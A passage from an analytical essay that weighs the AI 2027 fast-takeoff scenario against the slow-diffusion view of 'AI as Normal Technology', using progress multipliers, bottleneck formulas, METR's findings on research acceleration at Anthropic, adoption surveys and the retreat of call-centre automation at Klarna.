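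The zones also depend on a political choice, which the scenario explains by an arms race. If the United States and China were racing closely but both still applied their ordinary rules to AI projects, the scenario's main explanation for AI's rapid spread would fail.

### The feedback loop

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, divides the feedback into stages in *Updates from METR report* (2026). In plain words, the loop is:

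better AI → more research labour → more research → better AI

*AI 2027* measures the strength of the loop with a *progress multiplier*. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in 1.5 weeks without AI. Algorithmic progress means better methods, as opposed to more computing power.

| Date in the story | Multiplier | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
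| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Helps researchers to write code |
| January 2027 | 3 | Nearly matches the best people at running experiments |
| March 2027 | 4 | Does all the coding |
| June 2027 | 10 | Does most of the research, with advice from people |
| September 2027 | 50 | Does AI research better than any person |

Overall AI progress speeds up less than algorithmic progress does. AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress to algorithms and half to growth in computing power, which AI does not speed up. Multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress by 10 therefore multiplies the overall pace by 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5, which AI 2027 rounds to 5.

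In March 2027, the 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times normal speed, but the multiplier is only 4. The company still has to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of computers, and extra coders help less and less. A simple formula shows how strongly such a bottleneck limits the gain:

Speed-up = 1 / (b + (1 − b) / s)

Here b is the share of research time that AI cannot shorten, and s is how many times faster AI makes the rest. If b is 25% and s is 30, research goes 3.6 times faster. Even if coding took no time, research would go only 4 times faster.

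The bottleneck has a much larger effect when the loop repeats. Suppose people working without AI would need 12 months to build each new generation of AI, and each generation does research labour twice as fast as the one before. The table shows how many months each generation takes, depending on how much of the 12 months is spent on experiments that nobody can speed up.

| Generation | No fixed time | 3 months fixed | 6 months fixed |
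|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Total | 23.3 | 32.4 | 41.6 |

The differences are modest for the first five generations. The next five would take about three weeks in total with no bottleneck, over 15 months if each generation needs three months of fixed experiments, and over 30 months if each needs six. Progress would settle at four generations a year with three months of experiments and two a year with six, which is still fast but no longer explosive.

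The table assumes that every generation takes the same amount of work. If each one needed twice as much as the last, the doubling in speed would cancel the extra work, and every generation would take 12 months even without a bottleneck. Davidson's key question is whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating when computing power stays fixed.

*AI 2027* answers yes, which requires the bottleneck to shrink very quickly. By the formula, a multiplier of 50 is possible only if b is 2% or less, while the multiplier of 4 six months earlier is possible with b as high as 25%. Kokotajlo's team expects AI to choose better experiments and get more out of each one. Alexander says the team asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go with many AI assistants and the same computing power, and most answered "somewhat faster". He expects many small gains of this kind to compound. They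 might, but the researchers' answers are weak evidence for a factor of 50.

FutureSearch, a company that made its own estimates for the project, gave more weight to bottlenecks. According to its *AI 2027 Update*, its forecasters expected superhuman coders in 2032 because of limits on research, commercial distractions and government intervention. In April 2026 the post moved that date only one year earlier, to 2031, even though it found many of the scenario's early events uncomfortably close to reality.

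### Ten steps at 90%

A single detailed path is easier to check than a set of contrasting scenarios without probabilities. *AI 2027* gives dates, revenues and multipliers, so readers can find the first place where it goes wrong. The AI Futures Project offers $100 to anyone who finds an error and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. To write out each step, the team also had to deal with questions they could otherwise have ignored, such as who would guard the AI systems against theft.

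But each extra detail makes the whole story less likely, as with the British Slow Burn scenario. If a path has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

However, the steps of a good scenario are not independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI research accelerates, and each of the ten steps then has a 97% chance. If research does not accelerate, each has a 62% chance. Any one step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now:

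0.8 × 0.97¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.62¹⁰ = 59%

Correlation also makes early checks more useful. In this example, seeing the first five steps come true raises the chance of the other five from 71% to 84%. If the steps were independent, that chance would be 59% whether or not the first five came true, so grading the first half of a scenario would not help predict the second half.

The predictions in *AI 2027* for 2025 and 2026 could come true because old trends continued, while those for 2027 also need a strong feedback loop. The two halves therefore mainly test different things. Some later events, such as Chinese spies stealing Agent-2 in February 2027, depend on neither the trends nor the feedback loop.

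A path can be useful without coming true exactly if it represents a wider group of similar futures. *AI 2027* represents futures in which AI advances relatively quickly. Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year for an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself), but his median was 2028 when the scenario came out, and his colleagues' medians were later. Alexander called the story an "80th percentile fast scenario". The team also thought that the events of 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower. The title makes it easy to mistake 2027 for the team's central forecast.

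### Grades and changing dates

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable quantities had advanced at 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to 75%. The 65% figure depends on the method of averaging. Averages over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while the median over individual predictions was 84%. They judged most qualitative predictions to be on pace. At 65% of the predicted pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027.

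That calculation stretches every part of the scenario equally. If the feedback loop is weaker than the team expected, actual progress will fall much further behind the scenario in its second half, and nobody could have detected this from the grades for 2025.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It also recorded a clear miss. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the update found no sign of this.

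Revenue seems to have kept up better. AI 2027 projected that its leading company would earn $35 billion in 2026. By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July, so at least one of them was at $50 billion or more. A rate in July is not the same as a full-year total, but customers have been buying AI at least as fast as the scenario expected.

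The team has changed its dates several times and has also changed its milestones. An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is the equivalent for all AI research.

| Time of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028 |
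| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The January figure reflects a new model that the team published in December 2025. The model used METR's time horizons, the lengths of software tasks that AI can complete, to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. Its main weakness is that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need.

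Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained the return to earlier dates in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. New models had kept up the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered the time horizon he thought necessary for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At four months per doubling, the second change alone brings the date forward by about six months, so a good part of the move came from a judgement about how capable an Automated Coder has to be.

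By August the team preferred *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. They assumed the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On those estimates, the uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

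The date this method gives depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because developers who relied on AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4, which is probably too high. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

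Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made the November change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published an assessment of research at Anthropic. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Because the forecast is conditional, a government that imposed a pause in response to it would not prove it wrong.

The team's large changes of date do not discredit it, since forecasters should respond to evidence, and the dates have moved both earlier and later. But the forecasts have depended heavily on a few measurements by METR, so they are not independent of METR's findings.

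### Evidence from inside the companies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct test of the loop so far. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, reviewed internal data, and concluded that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

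The size of the acceleration is less certain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main estimate at 1.9 times the old pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

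If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

A rougher calculation from the scenario's text gives a smaller lead. If half of progress comes from algorithms, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires a multiplier of 2.4. OpenBrain passes that level by January 2027, about three months after METR's assessment. The estimate of 1.4 for all developers would imply a multiplier of only about 1.6, close to the scenario's figure for early 2026. Reality could therefore be somewhat ahead of or behind the scenario, depending on whose models METR counts.

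Davidson considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion. Research at Anthropic has already sped up a lot without running into a limit on computing power, which counts against economists who expected that limit to bind very early, though it could still bind later. In the formula above, a multiplier of 2.4 rules out a bottleneck of more than about 42% of research time. If the bottleneck were 25%, Anthropic could be seeing the same acceleration today and never exceed a multiplier of 4. Forecasters have the same difficulty with adoption curves, because early data are weak evidence of where adoption will level off.

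Time horizons have grown more slowly than in the scenario. METR's later November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates a horizon of 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon would be about 56 hours in mid-March 2027. In *AI 2027*, AI can by then complete software tasks that take a person years, with 80% reliability, while METR's figure requires only 50%. Anthropic and its rivals may have better unreleased models, but those would have to be enormously better to close this gap. Perhaps AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to work alone for long.

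According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also tested models' judgement by having them try to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. The scenario expects "research taste", the ability to choose what to study, to improve later than coding, but it still has Agent-2 matching the weaker quarter of OpenBrain's scientists on this by January 2027. However, Lifland and colleagues cite preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

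Much of the acceleration may also come from training on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where developers can automatically check a model's answers and train it on the results. Faster progress in programming helps AI speed up AI research, because so much of that research is programming. The finding does not show that AI is improving equally fast at the work of a manager or a nurse.

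Writing more code does not speed up research by the same amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. METR's estimate of the speedup in overall progress is far below eightfold, as we would expect if other parts of research are a bottleneck. For example, if coding takes up 30% of research time, doubling coding speed makes research as a whole only 18% faster.

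*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He made the claim in an interview published on 29 November 2026, but did not say that the process runs without people. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, and that AI had helped to design them, generate training data and find bugs.

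His statement is weaker evidence of acceleration than METR's assessment, because he was describing his own lab, while METR is an outside evaluator that compared Anthropic's progress with an earlier period. AI could also do a large share of the research without speeding up progress, if each generation of AI takes more work than the last. Four releases in five weeks show how often the company launches models, which may have little to do with how fast the models improve.

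METR could help settle the question by repeating its assessment at several companies. If experiments take up a quarter of research time that AI can't shorten, and half of progress comes from computing power, AI can make overall progress at most 2.5 times as fast. An AI-driven speed-up of 3 would show that the bottleneck is smaller than that or is shrinking, as *AI 2027* requires. If the speed-up stayed near 2.5 for a year while models kept improving at research, the bottleneck would probably be real, and OpenBrain's path from 4 to 50 would look very unlikely.

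## AI as Normal Technology: the case for slow diffusion

Hospitals, courts and factories might take decades to change even if AI companies automate their own research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply a minor effect. They expect AI to transform the economy as gradually as those did, with people staying in control of it.

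### Four stages, four speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Narayanan's World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each, a way to measure it and the things that slow it down:

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
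| Product development | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people with and without the product | Models can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals build simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Suppose the stages take 2, 3, 5 and 15 years. If faster AI research cut the first stage, invention, to zero, the total would fall only from 25 years to 23.

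In practice the stages overlap, and the later ones also slow the earlier ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of practice against itself to play chess better than any person. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each version had to perform well on real roads before engineers could safely test the next one more widely. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to resemble driving more than chess. Firms keep much of what they know secret, and many of the habits that make a workplace run are unwritten. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

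Fields where mistakes are dangerous adopt AI especially slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier compiled about 50 uses of software that makes predictions about individuals, such as who will commit a crime or make an insurance claim. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is the record of tools like the sepsis predictor made by the hospital software company Epic. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

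Benchmarks are poor predictors of such failures. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, quotes its explanation that the exam mostly tests how well people recall and apply memorised information, which language models are good at. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the easier a skill is to test, the less it tends to resemble professional work.

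Organisations are the last obstacle, and factory electrification is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation keeps the other parts slow. In law, some of the gain may disappear because both sides in a dispute use AI to do more work against each other.

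### A high ceiling, reached slowly

The essay forecasts transformation "on the timescale of decades". Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking it. They also say AI will not become a niche that most people can ignore.

"AI as Normal Technology" forecasts a high ceiling and a low growth rate. A confined branch has a low ceiling, but the two can look alike for years. Suppose AI does about 2% of a country's work in 2025. On a slow curve with a ceiling of 90% (r = 0.15, midpoint in 2050), it would do 8.6% in 2035, 29% in 2045 and 81% in 2065. On a confined curve with a ceiling of 10% (r = 0.3, midpoint in mid-2029), it would do 8.3% in 2035 and never more than 10%. A government that mistook the slow curve for the confined one would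 not have planned for AI's growth in the 2040s.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they tell readers not to change their minds in response to a disappointing or impressive new model. The British government's scenarios don't include this combination of rapid progress and slow effects.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view in *AI as Normal Technology* is hard to refute. The *AI 2027* team has asked them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will be much like 2025. They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045, and they call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". If organisations quickly handed control to AI, that would not refute the whole essay, because part of it could be read as advice that nobody followed.

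Still, they have named several observations that would count against their view. Narayanan gave three in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who was then at the funder Open Philanthropy. He said it would be a big shift if 2025 or 2026 brought a general personal assistant that could book flights and send emails, worked out of the box, and was good enough that people wanted to use it. He would also be impressed by an AI that learned a practical skill, such as drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in a laboratory. He would substantially change his views if AI companies began letting their own systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money.

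The essay also predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

None of these tests includes a numerical benchmark for diffusion. A forecaster could take one from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which the median economist expected AI to assist with 24% of US work hours in 2030 if AI progress was rapid. If the actual figure turned out to be much higher, the claim that diffusion will take decades would be difficult to defend.

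### Hiring an AI

The Carnegie Endowment notes that some researchers expect AI systems to work as "drop-in remote workers". If they are right, the history of machinery may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Factory owners had to rearrange their machines to get the full benefit of electric motors, but employers can usually hire someone without rearranging the office.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He quotes the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join a new economy immediately, without anyone redesigning it for them. Patel thinks a human-like AI would be even easier to bring into a firm because it could read all of the firm's messages and documents in minutes. Hiring a person is also risky because good and bad applicants are hard to tell apart, but a firm could copy an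 AI that had already done well.

AI could also do much of the work of integrating itself into firms. *Lab vs. Life* notes that in earlier waves, firms restructured jobs around the technology. A sufficiently flexible AI might instead adapt itself to the job. In a retail example from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, AI recommended products that the shop did not stock because nobody had informed the purchasing staff. A more capable system could also place the orders, or write the new procedure for ordering.

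In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replies for the *AI 2027* team and says this is already happening. Hospitals bought sepsis predictors after long meetings and expensive technical work, but doctors started asking ChatGPT about treatment plans on their own, often without involving the hospital.

These arguments are strong where the obstacle is the cost of reorganising or training, but much weaker where it is the law. A foreign doctor with every necessary skill may still need a local licence before treating anyone. Similarly, an AI could draft a hospital's new procedures in an afternoon, but the hospital's insurer and regulator would still have to accept them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Alexander replies that superintelligent AI could help persuade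 bureaucracies to cut red tape, but that requires an AI far more powerful than one that matches a good remote employee.

He also argues that the boldest adopters matter more than the average adopter. In *AI 2027*, the adopters that matter are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and a hospital that waits until 2050 makes little difference. Cotra makes a similar point about misuse, since criminals do not wait for a regulator's approval.

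Slow diffusion is little comfort when it slows defenders more than attackers, as in a recent case from cryptography. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that eight technology companies and the US government are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography after recent advances in the field, which he treats as a warning about what AI can do. An attacker needs to adopt a new method only once, while the defence has to spread to nearly every computer that holds a secret.

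### Slow diffusion or a missing capability?

Patel also rejects slow diffusion, the usual explanation for why AI has had so little effect outside programming. He calls it "cope", an excuse for models that cannot yet do the work. Companies hire people all the time, and he thinks they would already be spending trillions of dollars on AI if it could replace knowledge workers, who together earn tens of trillions a year. In a summary quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he says stodgy managers are not the reason the largest American firms are holding back.

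He thinks AI models lack the ability to learn on the job. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist makes many other small judgements every week. Building a training programme for each one would cost more than it saved, whereas a human assistant would learn them all by doing the work.

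From outside, this looks exactly like slow diffusion, because the model passes the test and the laboratory doesn't use it. Cotra gives a related explanation for unreliable agents. Models may be superhuman at coding but still worse than people at noticing and correcting their own mistakes. Once they catch up, reliability could improve quickly.

The two explanations lead to similar forecasts for the next few years and very different ones afterwards. Patel expects AGI within a decade or two of 2025, and human-level learning on the job perhaps five to ten years after 2025. After that, he expects AI to spread extremely fast. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slow pace to continue. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that gradual effects at the start do not show that AI will go on behaving like past technologies.

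Some evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow diffusion. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Use rose dramatically after GPT-5 automated the choice of when to think. But GPT-5 was also a new model, and limits on free accounts may have held the earlier figure down. Even so, the main reason so few people used this useful capability seems to be that they had to select it from a menu.

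Revenue is better evidence for Patel's view. In December 2025 he expected AI models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. By Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026. Customers seem to buy quickly when models improve, although $100 billion is still at most 1% of what knowledge workers earn.

Comparing new firms with old ones would be a more direct test, because new firms have no old procedures to change. If new firms used AI for most of their work and took customers from established rivals, then AI would be capable enough, and the old firms' habits would be what was slowing adoption. If new firms used AI as little as old firms in the same business and under the same rules, Patel would probably be right that AI still lacks something.

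Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that the missing capability may itself depend on diffusion. An AI can learn on the job only if a firm puts it to work, and firms will be slow to do that while its mistakes are expensive. Patel partly agrees, since he imagines many AI agents learning at work and pooling what they learn. But he expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn most of what there is to learn, which would not take decades. Narayanan conceded to Cotra that closing the gap between capability and reliability does not have to take long, though he thinks it is likely to.

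### Common ground with AI 2027

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where participants looked for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed about and found none.

They agree that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists. Strong AGI here means AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI in the next decade, the result will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed, which is the clearest test of it they have offered.

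*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree about whether anyone can build strong AGI in a laboratory. *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will produce it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system together with its surroundings, so building it would require long use in the world, and that use would determine how fast it developed. Their case for slow change therefore depends more on a claim about capability than their guide suggests. They say that effects will be slow even if capabilities advance quickly, but they make an exception for strong AGI and rely on it not arriving suddenly.

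The statement's near-term expectations can already be compared with events:

| Expectation | Date given | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI may beat experts on most existing benchmarks | 2027 or 2028 | Plausible, but not yet due |
| AI may still be unreliable at simple tasks such as booking a flight | End of 2029 | Open |
| AI will not independently discover new science | Early 2029 | In serious doubt |
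| AI will not work alone for long periods | Until strong AGI | Weakening |
| Strong AGI will probably not exist | Before 2029 | Still true, but the *AI 2027* authors have moved their forecasts earlier |

Progress on benchmarks has been very fast, as Todd found with FrontierMath, although the statement did not name that test. METR's estimate that AI can complete 27-hour software tasks also weakens the expectation that AI cannot work alone for long, but that estimate is for a 50% success rate, which is far below what an employer would accept from a person.

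There is less evidence about everyday reliability. A paper that Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, which fits this pattern but is one writer's impression. The statement adds little evidence, because its signatories said they would not be very surprised if agents were still unreliable in 2029, and they could say the same if agents became reliable.

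The expectation about discovery was firmer and has fared worse. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Because a person took part, the discovery may not count as made "independently", so the prediction may still hold for now. A strict reader could also say that mathematics is not science, since it needs no experiments, and it is the field where Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits apply least. But more than two years remain, and it would be surprising if AI made no important discovery alone in that time.

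The workshop had shown that the two camps gave the same answer on almost every question about the period before 2029. Scoring those shared predictions cannot favour either view, because a failure would count against both.

When they signed the statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033. The *AI 2027* team now expects AI to outperform human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In the same month as that forecast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than capabilities will. They also announced STABL, a research organisation that will gather evidence on diffusion and on the prospects for recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic is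 some evidence against their view, but it does not meet Narayanan's test, which was about giving AI authority over people and money.

### Wide but shallow

On 16 November 2026, the US Federal Reserve held a conference on AI and productivity in San Francisco. Economists told the Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, that firms rather than technology set the pace of adoption and that AI use is "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026).

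Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point with older figures. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If 40% of workers used it, the average user spent between half an hour and three and a half hours of a 40-hour week on it. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time on the work it assisted. The Forecasting Research Institute later gave its economists a figure of 3.4% of work hours, but the 2024 range is too wide to show how much use had grown by then.

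Alexander is right that AI use has spread widely. He cites surveys in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and 51% of government employees used it at least several times a week. Electric motors spread through factories far more slowly. But a worker can try a chatbot without permission, so these figures mainly show that AI is easy to start using.

Estimates of how widely doctors use AI depend on which uses are counted. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of respondents used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Much of the other use was for work such as transcribing notes. The second survey supports slow diffusion, as does the British radiology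 census, which found that AI was common but usually left workloads unchanged.

"Wide but shallow" use fits both Patel's explanation and Narayanan and Kapoor's, since people would also use a tool only for small tasks if it could not do large ones. The economists' other finding, that firms set the pace, more clearly supports Narayanan and Kapoor.

In *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, Brown (2026) reports that technology executives at the conference described major productivity gains. They and the economists may both be right, because technology firms have adopted AI much faster than other firms. The investor Marc Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's economic impact. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that rules can hold back a capable technology, though they partly welcome this effect and he presumably regrets it.

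Fed Chairman Warsh suggested that AI could keep growth well above its long-run average by speeding up the production of ideas. He also warned of job losses and a fall in share prices if AI investments disappoint. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that the Fed's staff have begun evaluating scenarios for AI.

Those scenarios should allow for severe local damage even when average use is low. Central Banking reports that white-collar workers may experience a "China shock", like the lasting job losses in American manufacturing towns after competition from Chinese imports. If AI did only 3% of a country's work, but all of it in an occupation that accounted for 6%, AI would be doing half the work in that occupation. Surveys of how many hours people spend using AI at work could miss this entirely, because people who have lost their jobs to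 AI have no work hours to report.

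## Call centres: incumbents that adopt AI themselves

Forecasters have often named customer service as work that AI would take over early. Such forecasts tend to compare AI with call centres as they are today. But a company that runs a call centre can buy the same AI as a newcomer, and by the time the newcomer arrives, the company's costs, services and staffing may all have changed. (Anthropic's model of the US economy cannot represent such a response, because its firms do not choose whether to adopt AI.)

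### From replacement to rehiring

The technology research firm Gartner (2022) predicted that AI would cut the labour costs of contact centres by $80 billion in 2026. It estimated that there were about 17 million agents worldwide and expected AI to automate 10% of their interactions by then, up from 1.6%. If the whole saving came from that 10%, the average agent would cost about $47,000 a year, which seems too high for a workforce with so many people in countries like the Philippines. Gartner was probably also counting partial automation, such as software that takes a caller's name and policy number before an agent picks up.

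Expectations rose after ChatGPT's release. A March 2023 Goldman Sachs report estimated that 300 million jobs could be exposed to automation (Fortune, 2025). In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, told a Federal Reserve audience that some kinds of jobs would be "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as the clearest example. He had changed his tone eleven months later, according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

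In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced results that seemed to prove the forecasters right (Klarna, 2024). Its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of its customer service chats. The company estimated that this was the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as before and that the time to resolve a request had fallen from 11 minutes to under 2.

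In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. But *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the company had only two new freelance agents at the time and still wasn't replacing employees who left. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped freelancers would eventually replace Klarna's few thousand outsourced agents.

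If two thirds of the chats amounted to the work of 700 people, the other third should have needed only 350, far fewer than those few thousand outsourced agents. Either the remaining chats took much longer, or most of the agents did something other than chat. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person. He called it "basically" a filter, which fits the idea that AI had taken the quick questions.

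Gartner revised its forecasts too. In June, Gartner (2025) predicted that half of the organisations expecting large cuts to their customer service workforce would drop those plans by 2027. In September, Gartner (2025) predicted that no Fortune 500 company would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028, though it still expected fewer agents. CX Today's *AI Won’t Kill the Customer Service Agent* points out that Gartner also expects AI to handle 80% of routine enquiries on its own by 2029, and that if half of the organisations drop their plans, the other half will go ahead with theirs.

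Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work by 2027, under different job titles. This forecast is easy to fulfil, since a company that dismissed 200 agents and rehired two would count. In a forecast from October, Gartner (2026) expects employers in all industries to rehire, by 2029, 30% of the employees they replaced with AI, unless they overhaul their workforce planning. This forecast is better defined because it is about the number of people rehired. But if few are rehired, Gartner, which sells advice to employers, could say that employers had overhauled their planning as it advised.

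### What happened to the jobs

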